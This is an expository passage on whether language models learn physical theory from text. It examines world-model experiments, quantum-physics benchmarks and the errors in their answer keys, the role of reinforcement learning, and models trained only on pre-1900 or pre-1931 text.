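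The Keplerian network predicted the rest of a single orbit better than the Newtonian one did, because 100 noisy positions determine an ellipse more accurately than two positions determine a force. An ellipse is a real regularity and far more compact than a list of positions, so a network that hasn't learned Newton's law may still have learned another, as this one learned Kepler's.

### Changing what the network has to predict

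Another possible cause is the training objective. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so Teoh and colleagues argue that nothing forces it to summarise the past in a compact state. In addition to next-token prediction, they trained the network to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next token. They proved that a network that does both tasks perfectly has a state containing everything in the past that matters for the future. In their experiments, this training gave more compact representations and better planning than next-token prediction alone.

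Training a network to predict several tokens ahead can also help, but Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that it can introduce errors. They trained a tiny network on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When they also trained it to predict two steps ahead, it began to favour a step from A to D, which was on neither route, because D leads to the same place as C. They reduced such errors by also training the network to match its own later internal states, and reported more legal routes and greater robustness on the Manhattan taxi data.

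In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) give the clearest comparison of training objectives. They define understanding as learning a constraint and working out its consequences. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which each action moves the system from one state to another. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. They left 5% of such steps out of training, choosing only steps that a network could infer from the rest if it had learned the constraint.

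They trained networks on the same two-step paths in two ways. In ordinary training, the network saw the state after each action before predicting the next. In what they call compositional training, it saw only the starting state and the actions, so it had to keep track of the state in between. Networks trained either way learned the steps they had seen. With ordinary training, transformers and several other types of network did no better than chance on steps left out of training, except in a trivial world where two actions were identical. Making the transformer up to 17 times larger or training it longer didn't help. With compositional training, the networks got about 96% right in worlds where actions undid each other, could happen in either order, or combined into a third action.

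Compositional training had limits too. No network learned that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start. Accuracy also fell when one missing step depended on another. A transformer trained on two-step paths got 95% of the missing steps that followed directly from what it had seen, but 49% of those that required inferring another missing step first, and 15% of those that required a further round of inference. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%.

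Detkov and Thomson also trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters on facts about families. Models trained on sentences that included the person in between, such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", almost never gave the right name when asked for Dana's grandparent. Models trained on sentences that left that person out, such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", got such questions right 73% of the time. The second kind of sentence nearly states the answer, which probably explains some of the difference. In an artificial world with a similar constraint, accuracy fell from 92% to 50% when the researchers removed paths that revealed the answer.

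These worlds are harder to learn than physics in one respect, because their states are arbitrary labels and a network can't estimate one answer from nearby ones, as it can with the angles of a magnet. The networks were also small, and the language models had to recall facts from further training. They might have made the same inference if the facts had been in the prompt.

### Applying the tests to spin

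The compression and distinction tests would work for spin problems without access to a model's activations. A particle that has just been measured "up" at 40 degrees is in the same state as one that has just been measured "down" at 220 degrees, so a model should give both particles the same probabilities for any later measurement.

A particle that came out "down" at 40 degrees is in a different state from one that came out "up" at that angle, and at most angles a model should give the two different chances of coming out "up" next. At 130 degrees, however, both chances are exactly 1/2, so a question about that angle alone would not reveal the mistake, and neither would the exercise at 120 degrees. Similarly, a test of the next legal move does not detect a program that ignores the board.

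There is also a counterpart to the difference between Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force. A network that has learned only the curve cos²(θ/2), and not the amplitudes behind it, can still predict a log of single measurements. The difference would show in a new experiment. A particle prepared "up" enters a magnet at 90 degrees, which splits its path in two. The experimenter brings the paths back together without recording which one the particle took, then measures it along the original direction. Someone who knows only the curve would multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results:

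(1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Quantum mechanics adds the amplitudes before squaring:

(1/√2 × 1/√2 + 1/√2 × 1/√2)² = 1.

The particle is certain to come out "up". Training a network only on single measurements would give it no basis for predicting this, however well it predicted the log, and the orbit results suggest that the network would probably get it wrong.

The comparison with language models fails here because textbooks describe this experiment and state the rule for adding amplitudes. The orbit network had to discover a law from its effects, as Newton did, while a language model only has to learn one that someone has written down. The network's failure is therefore much stronger evidence about whether prediction leads to discovery than about whether a language model can use the quantum mechanics in its training text. The test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more relevant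 to the second question, because those models were trained on text that states the law and still didn't apply it when the problem gave no hint that they should. A similar test for spin would describe the magnets and counts without using words like "spin" or "electron", then compare the answers with those to the same problem in textbook language.

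## How models score on quantum mechanics problems

Most of the evidence about language models and quantum mechanics consists of scores on exam questions, which are easy to collect. These questions usually name their topic, so they don't test whether a model can recognise a spin problem that isn't labelled as one. A model can get a question right by working out the answer, remembering it from the training text, or guessing. It can also lose the mark for a correct answer because the examiner made a mistake. Researchers have designed recent tests to rule out memory and guessing, but examiners' mistakes have turned out to be common.

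### Questions from university courses

*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) contains 769 questions from the free course materials of two universities and an online textbook library. The questions cover nine fields, including quantum mechanics, optics and string theory, and about three-quarters require algebra. Each question has eight possible answers, so random guessing would score 12.5% on average. Some of the wrong answers are the results of typical mistakes, as 1/4 would be in the 60-degree spin exercise.

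The test covered 27 models, with web search and other tools switched off. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest. No model that answers without first writing out its reasoning scored above 80%. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, so the scores describe only what models could do in 2025.

The course materials are on the public web, so the test questions or their answers may have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Minami and colleagues say that most of the courses keep problems and solutions in separate files, and that they edited the questions and wrote all the answer options themselves. They also translated the test into Japanese and got very similar scores, which they take as a sign that the models weren't just recalling questions and answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some networks use the same internal features for several languages, and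 a model given a question in Japanese might recall an answer it had learned in English. Changing the numbers in the questions would be a better check, since a model that has memorised the answer 3/4 for 60 degrees has no stored answer for 74 degrees.

In another variation, they took ten models that don't normally write out their reasoning and prompted them to work step by step. Many improved, but usually not by much.

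The models averaged only 29% on one question that experts had rated easy. A particle's angular momentum has components L_x, L_y and L_z, and the question was whether the values of L_x² + L_y² and L_z together identify the state. They do, because adding L_z² to the first quantity gives the total angular momentum squared, and that total and L_z are the usual labels for a state. gpt-oss-120b found two states with the same value of L_x² + L_y² and concluded that the answer was no. Its algebra was correct, but the two states had different values of L_z, so they weren't a counterexample.

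### A test with wrong answers in its key

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (February 2026), Rithvik reports results for 15 models that each attempted 20 multiple-choice tasks three times. The models averaged 92% on the five derivations and 42% on the five numerical tasks. However, at least two of the numerical tasks, as Rithvik states them, have the wrong answer in the key. This weakens the gap as evidence for the critics, who could otherwise argue that a system that had only learned how physicists write might well recognise a formula but be unable to use it.

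In one of these tasks, two spins start in the state 0.5|up, up⟩ + √0.75|down, down⟩ and interact for a certain time. The task is to calculate how entangled they are afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The interaction has the same effect on "up, up" as on "down, down", so the entanglement stays at its starting value of 2 × 0.5 × √0.75, or about 0.87. The answer key gives 0.71, but none of the options (0.00, 0.29, 0.71 and 1.00) is within the stated tolerance of 0.02.

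In the other task, a particle in a bowl-shaped potential starts off-centre, and the model has to find the chance that it isn't in the lowest energy state. The chance that it is in the lowest state is

2σ/(1 + σ²) × exp(−x₀²/(1 + σ²)),

where σ = 1.5 is the width of the particle's wave and x₀ = 2.5 is its distance from the centre. This comes to 0.135, so the right answer is 0.865. The nearest option is 0.83, with a tolerance of 0.03, but the key gives 0.71. A model that did the calculation correctly would probably choose 0.83 and lose the mark.

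That may explain a result that puzzled Rithvik. The five most capable models matched the key on this task in 7% of attempts, while the five cheapest matched it in 27%, about the rate for blind guessing. The stronger models may have matched it less often because they were better at the calculation, which is a simpler explanation than Rithvik's suggestion that they may have overfitted in training.

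Leaving out both tasks raises the numerical average only to 47%, so these two mistakes don't explain most of the gap between derivations and calculations. But only three tasks remain, and on one of them the models matched the answer key 11% of the time, less than half the rate expected from guessing. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can calculate. The models are also out of date, since the strongest were GPT-5 and other models from 2025.

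### Problems chosen because models failed them

For *CMT-Benchmark*, Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to write 50 new problems instead of using course materials. The problems are in condensed matter theory, which deals with the collective behaviour of large numbers of particles. GPT-5 solved 30% of the problems, and the 17 models tested averaged 11%. Eighteen were not solved by any model. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have surpassed them.

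The scores were low partly because the researchers could test a draft problem on GPT-4o and three of Google's Gemini models, then make it harder. This is a good way to find out what models get wrong, but it doesn't show how often models would solve a typical research problem.

Keeping only the problems that models fail can also raise the share of faulty problems in a test. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft problems have a wrong answer in the key, and that the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The models will fail 190 sound problems and all 50 faulty ones, so faulty problems will rise from 5% of the drafts to 21% of the test. Pan and colleagues had a second researcher check any problem that all four models failed, which should have caught some of these mistakes.

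Pan and colleagues' description of typical errors is more useful than the scores. One problem concerned a row of spins that tend to align with their neighbours. In the textbook version, a magnetic field points across the row, and flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged. If the field is weak enough, the spins settle in one of two opposite directions, which breaks that symmetry. Pan and colleagues added a second field that favoured one direction, which left no symmetry to break. Some models predicted the textbook transition anyway. Critics would expect this kind of mistake from a system that has learned what people usually write about rows of spins.

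### CritPt

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, took more precautions against models answering from memory or by guessing. More than 50 physicists wrote 71 challenges based on their own research, which took an average of over 40 hours of expert work each. They consider the challenges about as hard as the warm-up projects a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Seventeen involve quantum information and 14 involve atoms, molecules and light, with some overlap.

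None of the problems had been published, and Zhu and colleagues keep 70 of the answers private, so developers must submit a model's answers to a server for grading. The researchers tried to prevent guessing by avoiding quantities that often come out as 0, 1/2 or π. Most answers are long decimals, complicated formulas or short computer programs.

The one challenge they published in full concerns errors in a quantum computer. Its basic units, called qubits, have two states, like the spin of an electron. In an easier first question, or checkpoint, the computer prepares two entangled pairs of qubits, each in the state

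(|up, up⟩ + |down, down⟩)/√2.

One operation entangles each pair. After each operation, an error occurs with probability p and is equally likely to be any of 15 kinds. How likely are all four qubits to end up in the intended state?

Three of the 15 kinds of error do no harm. For example, flipping both qubits in a pair swaps the two terms and gives back the same state. Each pair therefore goes wrong with probability 12p/15, and the right answer is (1 − 12p/15)². An easy mistake is to answer (1 − p)², the chance that neither operation is followed by an error. If p is 0.1, this gives 0.81 instead of about 0.85.

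The full challenge adds a fifth qubit to detect errors, and the task is to find how accurate the result is after discarding the runs in which an error shows up. The answer is one fifth-degree polynomial in p divided by another, with coefficients such as 2048/3375, which is too complicated to guess.

For the September 2025 launch, Zhu and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each problem and averaged the results. Scores have since risen a good deal.

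| Date | Model | CritPt score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 0% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5, answering without written reasoning | 0% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5, able to run code | 10.6% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5, able to run code and search the web | 12.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.1% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 30.6% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with physics-intern | 31.4% |
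| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 35.7% |

Web search helped GPT-5 only slightly, which suggests that the answers weren't online. The Gemini 3 figure comes from an independent run that The Decoder reported. The May figures come from Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, which describes software that gives several copies of a model different roles and has them check one another's work. The same software also raised Kimi K2.6's score from 8% to 21.4%, so a low score from single attempts can greatly understate what a model can do.

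Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* gives the November score, which Claude Fable 5.2 achieved without software of this kind. The score is equivalent to solving 25 of the 70 problems, compared with about four for GPT-5 at launch. If both models were graded against the same official answers, mistakes in those answers can't explain the difference, because GPT-5 must have failed about 20 problems whose official answers could be reached. The 45 or so problems that Claude Fable 5.2 missed are harder to interpret, because either the model or the official answer could be wrong.

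### Checking the answers marked wrong

In 2026, researchers led by a group at Yale University checked 250 model answers that had been marked wrong on six widely used physics tests. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, only 12 were real physics errors. The researchers found mistakes in the questions and reference answers, ambiguous definitions, and graders that rejected correct responses. The audit covered only written problems with checkable answers.

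One leading model scored about 32% on CritPt and 94.4% on the 54 challenges that the researchers kept, but these figures aren't comparable because the second is a pass@4 score, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. A model with a 51% chance of solving each problem on any single attempt would score about 94% on this measure if its attempts were independent.

Removing problems can't account for most of the increase either. A score of 32% on 70 problems means the model solved about 22. Even if it had failed all 16 problems the researchers removed, its score on the remaining 54 would be only 41%. The rest of the increase must come from corrected problems and grading, the extra attempts, or ordinary variation between runs.

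This kind of audit is also biased in the model's favor. If researchers check only answers marked wrong, they can find cases where the model deserved a mark it didn't get, but not cases where it got a mark for a wrong answer that matched a faulty key. The 94.4% is therefore poor evidence of how often the model would be right on its first attempt. The finding about the 250 answers is much more informative. If it is correct, critics can no longer use low scores on these tests as evidence that strong models don't know the physics.

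CritPt has a revised version, CritPt v2, in which models can run code but have no internet access. Artificial Analysis reports v2 results separately. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it counts only a "hard subset" of v2 in its overall index of model ability, perhaps because the other problems no longer distinguish the best models.

### 49 out of 50

Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore, first gave a model a problem he had solved but never published. It got the problem wrong but did better than he expected. He and a colleague then asked other physicists for small unpublished results that would take even a leading researcher about a day to work out. These became TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 problems. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), 35 researchers took part, and the team released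 its preprint on 9 October 2026. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that the problems cover quantum mechanics, classical physics and cosmology.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 theoretical physics problems, at an average cost of less than three dollars per correct answer. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives the other scores as 46 for Claude Opus 5.5, 34 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 21 for GLM 5.3. The models could search the web, read papers and run calculations. Their accuracy changed little without internet access, so they weren't simply looking up what they needed. No model solved the remaining problem, a somewhat ambiguous one about finding the differential equation behind a given curve.

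Raju's team first gave GPT-6 Astra a score of nearly 90%. To find out where it had gone wrong, they showed it the human solutions, and it pointed out subtle mistakes in several of them. The team checked and accepted its answers, which meant that about four of the 50 expert solutions had been wrong. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of them, told reporters that he now has the model check one of his old papers every day, and that it has comments on almost all of them.

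These corrections weaken the critics' argument that a model learns only which answers careful authors give, because in several of these problems careful authors gave a wrong answer and the model gave the right one. They don't refute the argument completely, since the mistakes were new slips by individual physicists and not errors that many textbooks had copied. But the result is very hard to explain if the model has learned no usable part of the theory.

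An unpublished problem can still resemble published ones, and according to the iXBT article, this study can't completely rule out the influence of training data. The problems also call for known methods and have definite answers, so they don't test whether a model can choose a question worth asking. Raju thinks current models lack the "scientific taste" to do that. No written test can settle the question of grounding either.

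### Accuracy and the probability of the answer

A model that can solve new problems might still do better on some of them only because their answers resemble common text. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues at Princeton University tested for this in *Embers of Autoregression*. One of their tasks was to decode a message by shifting each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when they were likely sentences, but only 13% when they were unlikely strings of words, although the decoding was just as simple.

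GPT-4 also did better when the task was familiar. It was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 than at multiplying it by 7/5 and adding 31. People often write out the first calculation because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the second has no common use.

This is what you would expect from a network trained to match the text distribution. If its working leaves several answers open, it tends to give the one people are most likely to write. In a spin problem, that might be a familiar value such as 1/2 or 3/4. Unlike contamination, this effect can occur even if the question and its answer appear nowhere in the training text.

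McCoy's group repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. The training weakened the effect, and o1 did much better on unusual tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for likely messages to 47% for unlikely ones. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

Those results are too old to show how strong the effect is in current models. The TheoPhysEval scores suggest that it no longer stops the best systems from reaching answers nobody has written before, at least when they have tools and time to reason. But Raju's team didn't compare likely and unlikely answers to equally hard problems, so a smaller effect could remain. The models that predicted a textbook transition for Pan and colleagues' row of spins may have made a similar mistake, although unfamiliar problems can also be harder for other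 reasons.

A version of the Celsius test would work for spin. Researchers could describe an imaginary particle whose chance of coming out "up" is cos²(θ/3). At 60 degrees the answer is cos²(20°), or about 0.883. They could choose angles that make the arithmetic no harder than for an electron. A model that did well on electrons but kept using the electron's rule, cos²(θ/2), for the imaginary particle would be relying on what people usually write instead of the rule stated in the question.

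### Text prediction or reinforcement learning?

All the systems in these tests had been through post-training, often including reinforcement learning, so their scores don't measure how much the systems learned from predicting text. GPT-5's CritPt score fell from 5.7% to zero when Zhu and colleagues set it to answer without reasoning, but both scores come from the deployed system and reveal little about its base model.

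*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, published in April 2025 by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large, often in the hundreds.

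For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and after reinforcement learning it always solves the first but never the second.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 99.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50% | 50% |

The training has made the model far more useful, but the range of problems it can solve has shrunk. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied mostly made models more likely to use lines of reasoning the base model could already produce. If they are right, much of the models' ability to solve problems comes from text prediction.

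Critics of the study pointed out that a model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test for models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a question have about a 63% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore proposed in June 2025 to count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model they tested did better than its base model even with many attempts. However, they used another language model to judge the reasoning, and that model may have made mistakes. Yue and colleagues had checked some hard problems by hand and found that, for nearly all the ones their base model solved, at least one attempt had sound reasoning.

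*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, gave a stronger reason to doubt the conclusion. The researchers trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems, including logic puzzles, that the original model had failed in every attempt. It improved most on the tasks where the original model had done worst. But the original model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning with text prediction alone.

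Yue and colleagues' study relied heavily on the Qwen2.5 models, and even the base versions were trained partly on text generated by earlier models. Some of those earlier models had been through post-training, so some of what looks like a result of predicting human text may come indirectly from other kinds of training.

Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can reward a correct answer only after the model has produced one. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including a success. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is less than 0.1%. Training on easier problems first can bring harder ones within reach, which may be what happened in the NVIDIA experiment. But the model needs some ability to start with, and a language model gets most of that from predicting text.

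The spin exercise suggests how both kinds of training might contribute to correct answers. Suppose a base model fails to halve the angle one time in five, as often as the writers it imitates. Reinforcement learning would reward only the correct answers, and could soon make nearly all its answers correct. The model would have learned the half-angle rule from text, and learned to use it consistently from the rewards.

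Nobody seems to have run Yue and colleagues' comparison on research-level quantum mechanics. CritPt would suit it well, because its answers are so hard to guess that even 1,000 attempts would produce very few correct guesses. If a base model solved a good share of the problems within that many attempts, it would be strong evidence that the model had already learned much of the physics from text prediction. If it solved almost none, while its post-trained version solved many, reinforcement learning would account for more of the post-trained model's ability.

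## Models trained only on text from before quantum mechanics

All the systems in those tests had learned from text that explained quantum mechanics. To test whether a model can work out a theory its training text doesn't describe, researchers can train it only on writing from before the theory existed.

A model trained on a library from 1899 could learn the rule for polarised light, cos²θ, which Étienne-Louis Malus found in 1809. That would be a partial clue to the rule for electron spin, cos²(θ/2), which the library would not contain because nobody knew that electrons had spin. If the model got the half-angle rule from a description of the magnet and a few counts, it could not have copied the rule from its training text. But it could have fitted a curve to the counts, so a good examiner would also ask about the experiment with the split and rejoined path.

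Nobody before 1900 wrote a text that reports these counts, so we can't use an ideal text model of the library as a guide here, because it has no share of writers to match. A trained network's output would depend on its inductive bias.

Telling a current model to pretend it is 1899 doesn't work well. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally linked to the question.

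### Hassabis's proposal

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of general AI based on a date cutoff. A language model would be trained on what people knew up to 1911, to see whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes another version, with a cutoff of 1901, in which the model would have to come up with special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time.

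The year the training text ends matters a great deal because it determines which discoveries are left for the model to make. Einstein realised in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and he published the idea soon afterwards. A model trained on text up to 1911 could learn the idea from that text, so to reach general relativity it would mainly have to find the mathematics, which took Einstein another four years. For quantum theory, 1911 is too late to test the first steps, because Max Planck had introduced the quantum in 1900 and Einstein had applied it to light in 1905.

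### Hla's pre-1900 model

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an earlier date for Machina Mirabilis, a project he released in April 2026. He trained GPT-1900, a network with 3.29 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of English text from before 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one version of the model, he trained it further, first on physics texts, then on examples of physics questions with answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded its reasoning about physics.

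The prompts in this last stage described observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the spectrum of light from hot objects, radioactive decay, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model had to infer why the physics in its training text had failed. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in a closed lift, who can't tell whether gravity or acceleration is pulling him to the floor.

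The model mostly failed, and 张 describes its usual answers as imitations of old physics writing. Its best answer on the photoelectric effect was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which 张 considers close to the idea of the light quantum.

The answer resembles Einstein's theory more in its wording than in its content. Einstein proposed that light of frequency f carries energy in amounts of

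E = hf,

where h is Planck's constant. For violet light with a wavelength of 400 nanometres, E is about 3.1 electronvolts, and for red light at 700 nanometres it is about 1.8. Freeing an electron from potassium takes about 2.3. Violet light therefore frees electrons with up to 0.8 electronvolts to spare, while red light frees none, however bright it is. Pulses explain this only if their energy depends on the colour of the light, and that is the part of the theory the answer left out.

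The pulses may not have been new either. In 1896 and 1897 the physicist George Stokes argued in English that X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen had just discovered, were a rapid series of irregular pulses. A model trained on text from the 1890s could have taken the idea from the debate about X-rays and applied it to ordinary light. That would be sensible, but a much smaller step than inventing the quantum.

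Hla's page lists a physics score of 0.58 for this version without stating the scale, and calls a later version the best. He chose the point in training with the highest score, so the figure probably overstates the model's ability.

Hla says GPT-1900 is too small for meaningful reasoning, and independent tests support him. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several historical models a set of hard school science questions, most with four possible answers. The base version of GPT-1900 got 23.9% right, about the score expected from guessing. Qwen3-4B, a modern base model of similar size, got 51.6%. A model that can't answer school science questions was unlikely to find quantum theory, so its failure is very weak evidence about what larger models could do with the same text.

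### How later knowledge gets in

If a historical model did produce the theory, researchers would first have to rule out that someone had given it the answer.

Later text can enter the corpus through wrong dates. Luo and colleagues trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on text up to 1913, and found that it could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to series of publications that the library catalogue dated by their first year. The same error could affect the *Philosophical Magazine*, a physics journal that began in 1798 and published Bohr's theory of the atom in 1913. A filter that used the first year would include Bohr's papers in a corpus meant to end in 1900. The page for GPT-1905, a companion model that Hla trained on text up to 1905, lists institutional books among its sources.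 This is apparently the same Harvard collection in which Luo's group found the dating error.

Leaks are hard to measure in a weak model. Luo's group asked each model about 1,744 historical events and counted how often it added something correct to the description in the question. GPT-1900 did so for only 0.2% of events after its cutoff, but also for only 13.5% of events before the cutoff, which its training text was meant to cover. When a model can recall so little of its training text, the test can miss a leak that would show up in a better model trained on the same text.

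Modern knowledge can also enter through training after the text-prediction stage. According to Luo's group, the conversational version of GPT-1900 was trained on answers that a modern language model had written freely. That model's own training data included quantum mechanics, so its answers could reflect which questions and explanations modern physicists find interesting, even if they never mentioned quanta.

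Reinforcement learning can teach a model a theory without showing it any text about that theory. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers suggests that energy comes in packets, while others suggest hundreds of other odd ideas, and a judge who knows quantum mechanics rewards only the packets. Over 25,000 answers, the judge would reward the idea about 25 times, and the model could come to suggest it regularly. The model would only have guessed the idea, and the judge would have picked it out from the others. Rewarding the model for correctly predicting new measurements would be fairer, because physicists of the time had that kind of feedback too.

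The prompts can contain large hints. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results, and nobody could tell them which ones required a new theory. If a prompt describes the photoelectric effect and adds that existing physics cannot explain it, the model doesn't have to work that out. The prompt may also include evidence from after the training cutoff. For example, Philipp Lenard didn't report until 1902 that brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't give them more energy.

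Researchers could check for this by adding observations that the old physics explains, such as a lamp looking a quarter as bright at twice the distance. A model that also explained these with independent pulses would have learned what earns a reward rather than when the old theory fails.

### A larger model with a later cutoff

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Training it took roughly 47 times as much computation as the first stage of training GPT-1900, since computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

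The model, talkie, has a 1930 cutoff, so it can't be used to test whether text alone leads to quantum mechanics, which Heisenberg and Schrödinger published in 1925 and 1926. It could be used to test whether a model can reach later results, such as Bell's theorem. In 1964 John Bell proved that no theory in which particles carry fixed instructions and can't influence one another at a distance can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics for entangled pairs. His proof requires only a few lines of algebra and the quantum mechanics of 1930, so talkie would have the background needed to derive it.

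As a control, Talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap. Comparing the two models helps separate the limits of a network this size from the gaps in the old text.

They also tested talkie on Python, a programming language invented decades after its training text was written. They showed the model a few example programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved some, but all its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is evidence that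 a model can use a rule it has just seen for the first time, though talkie relied heavily on the examples.

Talkie's developers filtered its training text with a classifier that detects anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after 1932, and the full model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when someone asked the model whether a second world war was coming, it answered that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Asking a model about an event is therefore a poor way to find out whether its training text mentioned that event.

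A model's surprise at later text can rise for reasons other than its training cutoff. Talkie's surprise at short descriptions of events rises after 1930, as expected. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a model trained on classical Chinese, found a similar rise on its test text in models whose training text did not end at the supposed cutoff, so researchers need such models for comparison. The study also found that its model's knowledge thinned gradually from about 1820, because the court chronicles of the following reign were compiled only in 1856. A pre-1900 model may likewise have learned little of the physics of the 1890s, which is the part it would need most.

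Later results for talkie are mixed. In Luo's test, it did far better than the smaller historical models, recalling 34.5% of earlier events and their dates, compared with 5.6% for GPT-1900. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that talkie's conversational version struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions, although it wrote period passages better than GPT-4o did.

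A shortage of old text will limit any successor. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which they think is enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Much of that text comes from scans full of errors. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. There is less text from before 1900, and an English corpus leaves out the central papers on the light from hot objects, which were in German. So nobody can run Hassabis's test on a model that has learned from as much text as current frontier systems.

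### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that more text and computation wouldn't be enough. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of reasoning: deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the leap from experience to new axioms.

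Zahavy's example is general relativity. Training works by reducing errors, and Newton's theory of gravity had very few. Its one known failure was not predicting a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. A system that only reduced errors would have done the same. Zahavy argues that Einstein got further by imagining what a person in a falling or accelerating box would feel, which a model trained only on text can't do because it has never felt anything.

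Zahavy concedes that he thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might notice that Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's idea of time. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis. Because Einstein's idea about free fall was in print before 1911, a model could pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that Zahavy has in mind.

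His argument fits quantum theory less well, because there the error was large. In early 1900 the leading formula for the light from a hot object was Wilhelm Wien's. With T for the temperature and k for Boltzmann's constant, the intensity that Wien's formula gives, divided by the one that Planck's gives, is

1 − exp(−hf/kT).

For violet light from a hot furnace, Wien's formula and Planck's agree almost exactly. For infrared light with a wavelength of 51 micrometres at 1,500 °C, Wien's formula gives only about 0.15 times as much light as Planck's. Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured such infrared light in Berlin in the autumn of 1900 and found far more of it than Wien's formula predicted. Planck first found his formula by looking for one that fitted the measurements, which is induction in Zahavy's sense.

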